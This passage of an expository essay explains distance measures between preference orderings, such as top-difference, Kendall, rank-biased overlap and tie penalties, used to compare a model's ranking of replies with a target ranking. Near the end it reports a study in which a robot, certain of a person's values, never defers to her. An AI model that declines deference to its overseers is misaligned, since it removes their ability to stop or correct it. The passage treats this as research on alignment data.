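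These weights also don't measure how bad a particular mistake is. With a weight of 2 for *e* and 1 for everything else, sending *e* in place of either a correct answer or a refusal adds 3 to the distance.

### Equal menus are an assumption

The doubling rule counts each affected menu once, so it assumes that every menu matters equally. A mistake in Klamler's original argument shows that this assumption needs to be stated. Klamler claimed that five axioms uniquely determine his distance between choice functions, but Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2024), in *Christian Klamler's "A distance measure for choice functions"*, found that the claim fails in two ways.

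One of the axioms required the distance to stay the same when we add the same options to both choice sets from a menu. Klamler's own distance violates this axiom. Suppose two people choose {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} from a menu of four. These sets differ by four options. If we add *b* and *c* to both, they become {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*, *d*}, which differ by only two. Requiring the added options to be new to both sets fixes the axiom.

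Even after that repair, infinitely many other distances satisfy the axioms, because the axioms allow a distance to give menus of some sizes more weight than others. Klamler set the smallest distance overall to 1. Carpentiere and colleagues restore uniqueness by instead setting the smallest distance to 1 on each menu separately, which also makes the axiom about added options unnecessary.

### A formula that avoids listing menus

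Checking every menu is easy with five options but soon becomes impractical as options are added. With *n* options there are 2^*n* − *n* − 1 menus, which is 26 for five options, more than a million for twenty and about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty.

For strict rankings, it is simpler to count the sets on which the two rankings agree. We include sets of one option, where they always agree, so there are 2^*n* − 1 non-empty sets in all. Both rankings pick *x* from a set when it contains *x* and every other member is below *x* in both. Let *c*(*x*) be the number of options below *x* in both rankings. Each of them may be present or absent, so the rankings agree on *x* in 2^*c*(*x*) sets. The number of sets on which they differ is then 2^*n* − 1 minus the sum of these numbers. Each of those sets adds 2 to the distance, so

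*D* = 2(2^*n* − 1) − Σ 2^(*c*(*x*) + 1), summed over all options *x*.

For M3, all four other replies are below *a* in both rankings, and three are below *b*. The target has *d* and *e* below *c*, but M3 has nothing below *c*, so *c*(*c*) is 0. The target has only *e* below *d* and M3 has only *c*, so *c*(*d*) is 0 as well. Nothing is below *e* in the target, which makes *c*(*e*) 0 too. The formula gives

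*D* = 62 − (32 + 16 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 8,

which matches the count by hand.

The same five counts also give the Kendall distance, because every pair that both rankings put in the same order adds one to the count of its higher option. M3's counts are 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0, so it has seven pairs in the right order and three in the wrong order. M1's counts are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and M2's are 4, 3, 2, 0 and 0. Both add up to 9, so their Kendall distances are equal. The top-difference formula raises 2 to the power of each count before adding, so lowering a large count by one changes the sum much more than lowering a small one.

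Klamler (2006), in *On Some Distance Aspects in Social Choice Theory*, had already given an explicit expression for the distance between choice functions in terms of the strict rankings behind them. Nishimura and Ok derive theirs from a more general formula that also allows ties and gaps. For each option *x*, let *u*(*x*) be the number of other options that do not beat *x* in one ordering, *u*′(*x*) the number that do not beat it in the other, and *v*(*x*) the number that beat it in neither. Then

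*D* = Σ (2^*u*(*x*) + 2^*u*′(*x*) − 2^(*v*(*x*) + 1)), summed over all options *x*.

Here 2^*u*(*x*) is the number of sets from which one ordering would choose *x*, 2^*u*′(*x*) is the number for the other ordering, and 2^*v*(*x*) is the number of sets from which both would choose *x*. We subtract twice 2^*v*(*x*) because the other two terms each include the sets from which both orderings choose *x*. To include item weights, we multiply each item's term by its weight.

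### What counts as a large distance

A value of *D* is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum. Two strict rankings can differ by at most 2 on each menu, so the maximum for *n* options is 2(2^*n* − *n* − 1), and a complete reversal reaches it. This is 52 for five options and 2,026 for ten, so a distance of 30 is more than half the maximum for five options but less than 2 per cent of it for ten.

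Dividing *D* by its maximum gives M1 a score of 0.31, M2 0.04, M3 0.15, and M4 and M5 0.58 each. Baldiga and Green define a family of distances between strict rankings, based on the probability that following the two rankings would lead to different choices from a randomly drawn menu. When every menu is equally likely, that probability is *D* divided by its maximum, the score given here. An assistant that used M1 would therefore pick the wrong reply from 31 per cent of menus.

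A random ranking is another benchmark. It agrees with the target on a menu of *k* options with probability 1/*k*, so it errs more often on larger menus. With five options, its normalised distance averages 0.62, and M4 and M5 do only slightly better. With fifty options, the average is about 0.96, so a score of 0.5 would be much better than chance. The same score on the normalised Kendall distance is no better than chance.

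In long lists, the top-difference distance depends almost entirely on the top few options. Suppose two rankings of fifty options agree on the top ten, in order, and rank the other forty in opposite orders. They disagree on 780 of the 1,225 pairs, so their normalised Kendall distance is 0.64. Their normalised top-difference distance is less than 0.001, because they can choose differently only from menus that leave out all of the top ten, and fewer than one menu in a thousand does.

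That result is reasonable if people choose from such menus. But when all menus drawn from fifty options count equally, a typical menu contains about 25 options. An assistant that drafts three replies and sends one is much more likely to have none of its ten best replies on its menu, so a sum over all menus would understate how much the lower part of its ranking matters.

Ties raise the maximum because a choice set can then contain several options. With five options, the largest distance between two weak orders is 70, which is the distance between *a* ~ *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* and *c* ~ *d* ~ *e* > *a* > *b*. Nishimura and Ok prove that the maximum for weak orders on *n* options is *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) + 2 − 2^*r* − 2^*s*, where *r* and *s* are *n*/2 rounded down and up. When orderings may also contain gaps, the maximum is at least as large, but the preprint leaves its exact value open. Anyone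 who reports a normalised distance should therefore state what kinds of ordering the maximum covers.

### Averaging and clustering

Many standard methods for plotting models on a map, sorting them into clusters or finding an average for each cluster assume that the distances between models are straight-line distances between points in ordinary (Euclidean) space. Nishimura and Ok prove in the 2022 preprint that top-difference distances between partial orders cannot all be straight-line distances when there are three or more options, however many dimensions the space has.

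Even for strict rankings of three options, the number of menus on which two rankings choose differently cannot always be represented as a Euclidean distance. Three options give four menus with at least two options each. Going from *acb* to *abc*, then to *bac* and then to *bca* changes the choice on one menu, then two, then one, for a total of four. Since *acb* and *bca* also differ on four menus, the route is no longer than the direct distance, and in Euclidean space all four rankings would lie on a straight line. The same is true of the route *abc*, *acb*, *cab*, *cba*. Both lines pass through *abc* and *acb*, so they would be the same line, with *bca* and *cba* at opposite ends, seven menus apart. But *bca* and *cba* differ on only two menus, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

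The Kendall distance has the same difficulty. Both *acb* and *bac* would have to lie one third of the way along the line from *abc* to *cba*, which would put them at the same point even though they are two swaps apart.

A flat map of models must therefore distort some distances. Nishimura and Ok cite a theorem by Jean Bourgain showing that, in a space with enough dimensions, the distortion need grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of orderings. Clustering methods that use only the distances avoid this distortion.

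Another solution is to use the square root of *D*. We can describe each ranking by a list with an entry for every option on every menu. The entry is 1 if the ranking chooses that option from that menu and 0 if it doesn't. The squared straight-line distance between two such lists is *D*, so the square roots do fit in Euclidean space.

The average of several lists, however, usually doesn't correspond to any ranking. If half of a group ranks *a* above *b* and half ranks *b* above *a*, the average chooses each of them half the time. A single ranking chosen to represent the group can then only be close to the average. Baldiga and Green show that, as a result, the members of one group can be further from one another on average than the members of a second group, yet closer on average to their own group's best compromise ranking. In their example, half of the first group holds the ranking *abc*,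 a quarter holds *acb* and a quarter holds *bac*, while half of the second group holds *abc* and half holds *bac*.

The choice of distance can also change which ranking is the best compromise. Baldiga and Green give an example in which 49 per cent of people rank three options *x* > *y* > *z*, 48 per cent rank them *z* > *y* > *x*, and 3 per cent rank them *y* > *z* > *x*. The ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance is *y* > *z* > *x*, because small majorities prefer *y* to *x*, *z* to *x* and *y* to *z*. When all three options are available, this ranking selects *y*, which only 3 per cent of people rank first. The ranking with the smallest total top-difference distance is *x* > *y* > *z*, which selects *x*, the first choice of 49 per cent.

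A company that derives its target from several people's rankings would face the same decision. More people would choose *x* than *y* themselves, but everyone ranks *y* first or second, while 51 per cent rank *x* last. This advantage of *y* doesn't affect the top-difference distance, under which a second choice in place of a first is no better than a last choice.

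## How menu weights connect the two measures

If a model ranks *e* above *d* and the target ranks *d* above *e*, they pick different replies from the menu {*d*, *e*}. Each reversed pair is therefore a wrong pick from a menu of two. The Kendall distance counts only these wrong picks, while the top-difference distance counts wrong picks from menus of every size. Aveni and colleagues define a family of distances that contains both and many others in between.

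### Weights for menu sizes and for options

Each distance in the family keeps the option weights μ(*x*) that Nishimura and Ok allow and adds a size weight β_*s*, the amount that a difference in choice counts on a menu of *s* options. For strict rankings *R* and *R*′, the distance is

*d*(*R*, *R*′) = Σ β_|*S*| × μ(*M*(*S*, *R*) Δ *M*(*S*, *R*′)), summed over all menus *S*.

Here |*S*| is the number of options on the menu, and μ of a set is the total weight of the options in it. If one ranking picks *b* and the other picks *d* from a menu of three, that menu adds β_3 × (μ(*b*) + μ(*d*)).

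Suppose every option has a weight of 1. If β_2 is 1 and all other size weights are 0, only reversed pairs count, and each adds 2, so the result is twice the Kendall distance. If every size weight is 1, the result is the top-difference distance.

A designer who worries about falsehoods has to decide which menus count before choosing a weight for *e*. When all menus count equally, *e* needs a weight above 15 to put M2, which ranks a falsehood above a refusal, further from the target than M1, which swaps the two correct answers. When only pairs count, any weight above 1 is enough, because each model then goes wrong on a single menu.

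Pairs are the only menus on which the order of the last two options matters. If pairs have weight 0, M2 is at distance 0 from the target even though the two rankings differ, so the distance is only a semimetric. If the weights on pairs and on every option are positive, and no larger menu has a negative weight, the distance is always a metric.

### The five models, size by size

The next table shows how many menus of each size lead each model to a different pick from the target's.

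| Model | 2 replies (10 menus) | 3 replies (10 menus) | 4 replies (5 menus) | 5 replies (1 menu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| M5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

M1's error rate rises with menu size, from 10 per cent on pairs to 30 per cent on triples, 60 per cent on menus of four, and 100 per cent on the full menu, because larger menus are more likely to contain both *a* and *b*, the two replies it ranks in the wrong order. M3's error rate falls from 30 per cent on pairs to 10 per cent on triples and zero on larger menus, because larger menus are more likely to contain *a* or *b*, which it ranks correctly.

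If all menus of the same size are equally likely, M1 is therefore better for an assistant that always chooses between two drafts, and M3 for one that always chooses among three. An assistant that faces two drafts half the time and three the other half would pick wrongly 20 per cent of the time with either model.

A random ranking picks wrongly from half of all menus of two replies, two thirds of menus of three, three quarters of menus of four and four fifths of menus of five. M4 and M5 pick wrongly slightly less often than that on menus of two or three replies, but more often on menus of four or five.

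We can again use *c*(*x*), the number of options below *x* in both rankings, to fill in such a table without listing menus. Both rankings pick *x* from C(*c*(*x*), *s* − 1) menus of *s* options, where C(*m*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *m*. Summing over all options gives the number of menus of that size on which the rankings agree. M3's counts are 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0, so it agrees with the target on 6 + 3 = 9 of the ten triples. Aveni and colleagues use a version of this formula that includes the option weights, which makes every distance in the family quick to compute even for long lists.

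### How the weight of a swap falls down the list

In a list of *n* options, *n* − *k* − 1 options are below places *k* and *k* + 1, so swapping the options at those two places changes the pick on 2^(*n* − *k* − 1) menus. A long list has almost 2^*n* menus, so the swap affects about 2^−(*k* + 1) of them.

We can get the same answer by tossing a coin for each option to decide whether to include it, which is nearly the same as drawing a menu with every menu equally likely. Both swapped options have to be in the menu, which happens a quarter of the time, and all *k* − 1 options above them have to be out, which halves the chance again for each one.

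Swapping the top two options changes the pick on about one menu in four, and each step down the list halves that share. With 40 options, swapping the 10th and 11th changes the pick on about one menu in 2,048, so when all menus have equal weight, errors that far down barely affect the measured distance.

The decline is much slower on small menus. Swapping the options at places *k* and *k* + 1 in a list of *n* changes the pick on C(*n* − *k* − 1, *s* − 2) menus of *s* options, because the other *s* − 2 options on the menu must all rank below the swapped pair. The next table uses this count to compare swaps in a list of 40 with a swap of the top two.

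| Menus that count | Swap at places 10 and 11, relative to the top swap | Swap at places 20 and 21, relative to the top swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 100% | 100% |
| Menus of three | 76% | 50% |
| Menus of five | 43% | 11% |
| Menus of ten | 9% | 0.2% |
| All menus equally | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

For an assistant that chooses among three drafts, the Kendall distance is therefore a better guide than the top-difference distance.

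### Menus as a forecast of use

The weights are easier to choose and criticise when they are probabilities. In *Assent-maximizing social choice*, Baldiga and Green (2011) let each menu have its own probability of occurring. For a deployed system, the resulting distance is the share of its choices on which the learned and target orderings differ.

If a menu's probability depends only on its size, the size-by-size table is enough to calculate the distance. Suppose an assistant chooses among three drafts 80 per cent of the time and between two the other 20 per cent. M1's distance is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, and M3's is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. Best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one a scoring model ranks highest, shifts probability towards large menus.

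Menus of the same size may also differ in how often they occur, which the size weights of Aveni and colleagues cannot represent. Suppose an assistant always drafts three replies. On easy questions the drafts always include both *a* and *b*, so M1 always picks wrongly and M3 never does. On hard questions the drafts are always *c*, *d* and *e*, and the results are reversed. If 70 per cent of users' questions are hard, M1's distance is 0.3 and M3's is 0.7. Treating all menus of three as equally likely gives 0.3 for M1, which is right only by coincidence, and 0.1 for M3, which wrongly places M3 closer to the target than M1.

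Some menus may never occur. Baldiga and Green describe a society with two policy issues, each of which can stay at the status quo or change. There are four possible combinations, but if either issue may be off the agenda, only three menus can arise, two with two options each and one with all four. Similarly, if a product always adds a stock refusal to its drafts, the assistant never faces a menu without *d*.

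### Who supplies the forecast

Neither the target nor the learned ordering contains the probabilities. Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, study committees that must rank candidates before knowing who will accept the job. Their probabilities could be inferred from data, estimated by the person combining the rankings, or stated by the voters. Baldiga and Green suggest matching them to the observed frequency of choice problems.

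An assistant's developers are in the best position to do this, since they can log the drafts it chooses from. Before release they have only test traffic, which may contain too many easy or hard questions. After release, the forecast can go out of date when users ask different questions or the developers change how many drafts the assistant writes. The distance between the model and the target can then grow or shrink even if neither has changed.

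A poor forecast can cause only a limited error in the distance, because the distance is a probability. If the forecast puts 10 per cent of the probability on the wrong menus, any distance is off by at most 10 percentage points. If the estimates for two models are more than 20 points apart, an error of that size can't reverse their order.

Some comparisons hold under any forecast. M2 goes wrong only on {*d*, *e*}, and M3 and M4 go wrong there too, so M2 is at least as close to the target as either of them. M1 is at least as close as M5, because M5 goes wrong on every menu that contains *a*, including every menu where M1 does. But M1 and M3 never go wrong on the same menu, so their order depends on the forecast. Developers can check for comparisons that hold under any forecast before estimating probabilities.

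The wrong menus can also distort a target that a company derives from several people's rankings. Lu and Boutilier give a family of examples, one of which has 39 voters and four options:

- 19 voters rank them *w* > *x* > *y* > *z*
- 10 voters rank them *y* > *x* > *w* > *z*
- 10 voters rank them *z* > *x* > *w* > *y*

The ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance is *x* > *w* > *y* > *z*, because 20 of the 39 voters prefer *x* to *w*. But if all four options are always available, this ranking selects *x*, which disagrees with the first choice of all 39 voters. A ranking with *w* on top would disagree with only 20. Planning for pairs therefore nearly doubles the number of disagreements in this example. Lu and Boutilier prove that, when every option is always available, planning for pairs can never more than double that number.

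### Options that may be unavailable

Lu and Boutilier use a simple forecast in which each option is missing with probability *p*, independently of the others. Swapping the options at places *k* and *k* + 1 then changes the pick with probability (1 − *p*)² × *p*^(*k* − 1), since both must be available and everything above them must be missing. Each step down the list multiplies the weight of a swap by *p*.

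Raising *p* makes the distance depend more on the order of lower-ranked options. At *p* = 0, every option is always available, so the distance depends only on which option is ranked first. At *p* = ½, all menus are equally likely, which gives the top-difference distance up to a constant factor. As *p* approaches 1, almost every menu that offers a choice has exactly two options, so the distance ranks models much as the Kendall distance does.

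For the five replies, M1 goes wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and M3 with probability *p*²(1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*). M3 is closer to the target when *p* is below about 0.66, and M1 is closer when *p* is above it. At that value, only 1.7 of the five replies are available on average.

The independence assumption may not suit an assistant, because a question that makes one correct answer hard to draft probably makes the other hard to draft too. Lu and Boutilier say giving each option its own probability would be fairly straightforward, but they leave correlated availability to later work.

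### A limit on menu size

The setwise Kemeny distance in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) counts the menus, up to a chosen size, on which two orderings pick different items. A limit of two gives the Kendall distance, and a limit of *n* gives half the top-difference distance. With a limit of three, M1 and M3 each differ from the target on four menus, but raising the limit to four increases M1's count to seven and leaves M3's at four.

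When menus hold at most three options, swapping two neighbours in a ranking counts once for the pair and once more for each option below them. In a list of 40, a swap's weight falls steadily from 39 at the top to 1 at the bottom. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) argues that this weighting makes the rule more suitable for voting than the pairwise version, because candidates whom many voters place near the top gain influence. Finding the best compromise ranking remains hard with larger menus. *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-complete for every fixed limit on menu size of three or more.

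### Weights on places instead of menus

A weighted Kendall distance assigns a weight to swapping each pair of neighbouring places in a ranking. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other. Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012) introduced such a distance in *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* so that the top of a ranking could count differently from the bottom. Nishimura and Ok show that weights of 2^(*n* − *k*) for a swap at places *k* and *k* + 1 give exactly the top-difference distance.

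Place weights allow more freedom than menu probabilities do. *Weighted distances between preferences* (Can, 2014) allows a disagreement about the top two options to count either more or less than one about the bottom two. No set of menu probabilities can make the top disagreement count less. Suppose there are three options, and a swap at the bottom weighs 2 while a swap at the top weighs 1. The bottom swap affects only one pair, so each pair must weigh 2. The top swap affects one pair and the full menu, so the full menu would have to weigh −1.

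Weights that never rise down the list can fail as well. Baldiga and Green claim that any such weights correspond to some distribution over menus, but a small example contradicts them. Take four options and give the three possible swaps weights of 1, 1 and 0 from top to bottom:

- The bottom swap affects one pair, so pairs weigh 0.
- The middle swap affects one pair and one triple, so triples weigh 1.
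- The top swap affects one pair, two triples and the full menu. The triples already add up to 2, so the full menu would have to weigh −1.

Aveni and colleagues give the exact condition. The weights must not grow down the list, the drops from one weight to the next must not grow, the differences between those drops must not grow, and so on. A rule that counts every swap within the top five places equally and ignores the rest breaks this condition, because its weights stay level and then fall suddenly. A developer may have good reasons for such a rule, but a forecast of which menus the system will face can't be one of them.

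### Rank-biased overlap

Search engines raise a further problem, since two engines may return lists with only some pages in common. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap for lists like these. At each depth *d*, it takes the share of the first *d* items that the two lists have in common, ignoring their order. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor *r*, between 0 and 1, at each further depth:

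overlap = (1 − *r*) × Σ *r*^(*d* − 1) × (items shared by the first *d* places) / *d*.

M1 and the target have different first replies but overlap completely at every greater depth. M3 and the target share two of the first three replies and three of the first four, and overlap completely at every other depth. M1 therefore scores (1 − *r*) below the perfect score of 1, while M3 scores (1 − *r*)(*r*²/3 + *r*³/4) below it. The second gap is smaller for every value of *r*, so rank-biased overlap always puts M1 further from the target than M3, whereas either model can be further away depending on the menu probabilities.

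No menu weights reproduce rank-biased overlap. Under any distance that is based on menu weights and treats all options alike, M3's distance is the sum of the distances for one swap at places 3 and 4 and two swaps at places 4 and 5. Under rank-biased overlap, a swap at places 3 and 4 lowers the score by (1 − *r*)*r*²/3 and a swap at places 4 and 5 lowers it by (1 − *r*)*r*³/4, but M3's loss includes the second amount only once. The score therefore can't be read as the chance that the model and the target choose differently, though it is still useful when a model's list omits some of the target's options.

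## Ties, unranked pairs and conditional rules

The distances described so far compare strict rankings, but many targets contain ties or unranked pairs. Suppose a company labels three answers as compliant, three as having minor issues and three as violations. These labels rank 27 of the 36 pairs of answers and leave the other nine unranked. A model that scores answers will usually order those nine pairs too, and an evaluator has to decide whether that is a mistake.

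### A penalty for ties

*Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) notes that the simplest way to handle ties is to leave the Kendall count unchanged, so that only reversed pairs add to it. A model that ties all five replies then gets a perfect score of zero, because it reverses no pairs.

Fagin (2006) and four co-authors add a penalty *p*, between 0 and 1, for each pair that one ordering ties and the other ranks. As Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, state the definition, the distance is

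*K*⁽ᵖ⁾ = (number of discordant pairs) + *p* × (number of pairs tied in exactly one ordering).

Pairs tied in both orderings add nothing. Against the strict target, a model that ties everything scores 10*p*.

The penalised count is a metric when *p* is between ½ and 1. Smaller values violate the triangle inequality, even with only two options. The orderings *a* > *b* and *b* > *a* are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance *p* from the tie *a* ~ *b*. The total distance through the tie is therefore 2*p*, which is less than 1 if *p* is below ½. For values between 0 and ½, Fagin and his co-authors call the count a "near metric". The direct distance between two rankings can exceed the total distance through other rankings, but by a factor of at most 1/(2*p*). At *p* = 0 there is no such limit, because every ranking is at distance zero from the one that ties all the options.

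Many papers use *p* = ½, including *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), which compares rankings of game-playing strategies. When only the model has ties, ½ is the fraction of tied pairs it would get wrong on average if it broke each tie by tossing a coin. A model that ties all five replies scores 5, the same as a random ranking scores on average.

When the target has ties, however, a strict model can never reach a distance of zero. In the example of the nine labelled answers, suppose the company regards answers with the same label as equally good. A model that ranks every compliant answer above every answer with minor issues, and those above every violation, still scores 4.5 out of 36, or 0.125, because it breaks nine ties and each adds half a point.

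Bansal and Fernández-Baca also describe a stricter variant, the Hausdorff distance. It takes the number of discordant pairs and adds either the number of pairs tied only in the first ordering or the number tied only in the second, whichever is larger. A model that ties all five replies then scores 10, the same as a complete reversal. This distance is always between one and two times the penalised count with *p* = ½, but it can change which of two models is closer to the target. For example, a strict ranking with seven reversed pairs scores 7 on both measures, which places it further from the target than the universal tie on the penalised count but closer on the Hausdorff distance.

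### Tau-b and strict preference overlap

Kendall's τ_b corrects the rank correlation for ties. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses it to build a distance that runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. If *C* is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way and *D*₋ the number they rank in opposite ways, then

τ_b = (*C* − *D*₋) / √(*N*₁ × *N*₂),

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second orderings rank without a tie. For a model that ties everything, one of these numbers is zero and τ_b is undefined. An evaluator then has to report that the model has no score or choose one by convention.

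Strict preference overlap is the share of the target's strict preferences that the model keeps. A model that ties every option scores zero, and so does one that completely reverses the target ordering, because neither keeps any of those preferences. Karnysheva and colleagues use two of the measures described here in their study of a car assistant.

The next table compares six learned orderings with the strict target *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e*. The last column gives the top-difference distance.

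| Learned ordering | Penalised count (*p* = ½) | τ_b | Strict preference overlap | Top-difference distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* > *e* | 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 16 |
| M3: *a* > *b* > *e* > *d* > *c* | 3 | 0.40 | 70% | 8 |
| Two grades: *a* ~ *b* > *c* ~ *d* ~ *e* | 2 | 0.77 | 60% | 13 |
| Falsehood last: *a* ~ *b* ~ *c* ~ *d* > *e* | 3 | 0.63 | 40% | 34 |
| Universal tie | 5 | undefined | 0% | 49 |
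| Complete reversal | 10 | −1.00 | 0% | 52 |

The choice of measure determines whether M3 or the ordering that only puts the falsehood last is closer to the target. They tie on the penalised count. M3 is better by strict preference overlap because it gets seven pairs right and the other ordering gets four. The other ordering is better by τ_b because it gets no pairs wrong, while M3 gets three wrong. The ordering that puts the falsehood last matches the target on four of the target's ten ranked pairs and on all four of its own. Its τ_b is the geometric mean of those two shares, √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63.

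Strict preference overlap also ignores how a model orders pairs that the target ties. If the target is *a* ~ *b* > *c* > *d* > *e*, M1 scores 100 per cent. That score is right if the designers would accept either reply, but wrong if they want the model to treat the two alike, for example because *a* and *b* describe rival political parties. Swapping the target and the learned ordering also changes which preferences the overlap counts, so it is not symmetric and therefore not a metric.

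### When a model leaves pairs unranked

The mathematician Kenneth Bogart extended Kemeny and Snell's count of "at least as good as" statements from rankings to partial orders. A reversed pair still adds 2, and a pair that only one of the orders ranks adds 1. The total is twice the penalised count with *p* = ½, if unranked pairs are treated as ties.

Nishimura and Ok use four options to show that Bogart's count can give the same score to a model that misranks some replies and a model that ranks none. If the replies are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and the target is *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*, one model might swap the second-best reply with the worst, giving *a* > *d* > *c* > *b*, while another leaves every pair unranked. The first model reverses three pairs, which count 2 each, and the second leaves six pairs unranked, which count 1 each, so both score 6.

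Their top-difference distances are 8 and 17. The first model still sends *a* whenever *a* is on the menu, and is wrong only on the four menus made up of *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which adds 2. The second model rejects nothing, so its choice set on every menu is the whole menu. That adds 1 for each of the six pairs, 2 for each of the four triples and 3 for the full menu.

The models' actual picks lead to the same conclusion here. If the second model picks at random from the options it has not ruled out, it picks wrongly on 6.4 of the 11 menus on average, compared with 4 for the first model.

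With more options, though, the top-difference distance can penalize indecision too heavily. A wrong pick adds 2 on any menu, while a choice set that contains the whole menu adds 1 for every option except the best. With six options, leaving every pair unranked gives a distance of 129 from a strict target, while a complete reversal gives only 114. Yet a model with the reversed ordering sends the worst available reply from all 57 menus, while a random pick would be wrong on only about 38 of them. When the model has ties or gaps and the target has none, an evaluator who knows how the system chooses among tied or unranked options can count expected wrong picks instead.

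The top-difference distance also has the problem mentioned earlier, since it puts universal indifference and universal incomparability at distance zero. An evaluator can distinguish a tie from incomparability by adding a slightly improved option. Let *d*⁺ be a refusal that tells the user where to find the answer, which the target ranks above the plain refusal *d*. If the designers are indifferent between *c* and *d*, they must prefer *d*⁺ to *c*, so the choice set of {*c*, *d*⁺} is {*d*⁺}. If they cannot compare *c* with either refusal, the choice set is {*c*, *d*⁺}. Because these choice sets differ, the top-difference distance between the two orderings is now positive.

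Pair counts can distinguish a tie from an unranked pair without extra options, but the distance depends on how a tie is counted. In Nishimura and Ok's later paper, the extended Kemeny–Snell–Bogart distance counts a tie as two statements, each saying that one option is at least as good as the other. With five replies, an ordering that ties them all is then at distance 20 from one that leaves every pair unranked, as far apart as a ranking and its reversal. Their first paper mentions a variant that counts each of those statements as half, which reduces the distance to 10.

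### What forced choices do to a target with gaps

Preference data often hide unranked pairs because the person or model answering has to pick a winner. Chawla and colleagues, for example, required a choice even in trials where a model selects which person to sacrifice, so a model with no view about a pair could not report that. The prompt in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* allows a model to answer "NA" if neither response is clearly better, but "NA" could mean either that the two responses tie or that the model does not rank them.

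Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced choices make a rational person look unreliable. Suppose an annotator judges replies by two standards, and reply *x* beats reply *y* by Δ₁ on the first and Δ₂ on the second, with a negative number for a loss. When she has to choose, she gives the first standard a weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*. The weight varies slightly from one decision to the next, with mean *t* and standard deviation *s*. She then picks *x* with a probability of approximately

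Φ( (*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂) / (*s* × |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a partial answer beats a refusal by 1 on helpfulness and loses by 1 on caution, with *t* = 0.55 and *s* = 0.05. She picks the partial answer 84 per cent of the time and the refusal otherwise. If one reply beats another by 1 on helpfulness and by 0.5 on caution, she picks it almost every time. Her answers vary only where her standards conflict, but a system based on a single scale of value would treat this variation as error.

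Benavoli and colleagues study the consequences of forced choices in a formal game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may stop it. They prove that deferring is never the best option for a robot that sees the person as error-prone and is certain of her values. In 1,000 simulated games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred. If the person can answer that two options are incomparable, the apparent error disappears, and deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. They conclude that current alignment data are "flawed from the start" because annotators cannot give that answer. The proof concerns a simplified game, so it doesn't show how much forced choices harm a trained language model.

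Forcing a choice between unranked items can increase the measured distance. Suppose the designers leave *c* and *d* unranked, but 84 per cent of forced answers favour *c*. An evaluator who takes the majority answer as the target will record *c* > *d*. A model that ranks *d* above *c* is then counted as wrong about that pair, even though it contradicts nothing the designers believe.

### Filling the gaps by calculation

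An evaluator who needs a complete target can calculate one from the incomplete target. Nishimura and Ok define a best complete approximation as a complete ordering, with ties allowed, that has the smallest top-difference distance from the incomplete one. They prove that any such approximation keeps every original strict preference and tie, and only changes pairs that were unranked.

If *c* and *d* are the only unranked pair in the target and both rank above *e* and below *b*, the approximation ties them and its distance from the target is zero. If the target instead leaves *c* unranked against both refusals, *d* and *d*⁺, but prefers *d*⁺ to *d*, tying *c* with both would contradict that preference. The best approximation is then *c* ~ *d*⁺ > *d*, which changes the choice set only on {*c*, *d*}. The alternative *d*⁺ > *c* ~ *d* changes it on two menus, {*c*, *d*⁺} and {*c*, *d*, *d*⁺}.

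The pair count is much less useful for the same three replies. By the Kemeny–Snell–Bogart distance, the strict rankings *c* > *d*⁺ > *d*, *d*⁺ > *c* > *d* and *d*⁺ > *d* > *c* are equally close to the target and closer than either ordering with a tie, even though all three include preferences about *c* that the target lacks.

The approximation can still introduce a trade-off that nobody chose. Suppose a company gives each reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for helpfulness and one for caution. It ranks one reply above another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Nishimura and Ok show that the best complete approximation of such an order adds the scores, so a point of helpfulness counts as much as a point of caution. A reply with 5 for helpfulness and 1 for caution then ties with one that has 3 for each.

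Nishimura and Ok also suggest measuring how indecisive an ordering is by its distance from its best complete approximation. This measure has the same blind spot, because an ordering that ranks nothing would appear fully decisive. Its best complete approximation is universal indifference, which is at distance zero from it.

### The system still has to choose

One objection to target orderings that leave some pairs unranked is that a deployed assistant still has to respond. If its only drafts are a partial answer and a refusal, it has to send one of them, so the designers might as well decide in advance which it should prefer.

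Benavoli and colleagues cite research that explains many human choices as a two-stage process. A person first rules out every option that another option beats, then chooses from the rest using a secondary criterion, which is sometimes partly random. An assistant could work the same way. Evaluators would count a mistake only when it sent a reply that the target ordering rules out, and would test the secondary criterion separately. But if that criterion depends on which other options are available, the final choices may not reveal any single ordering.

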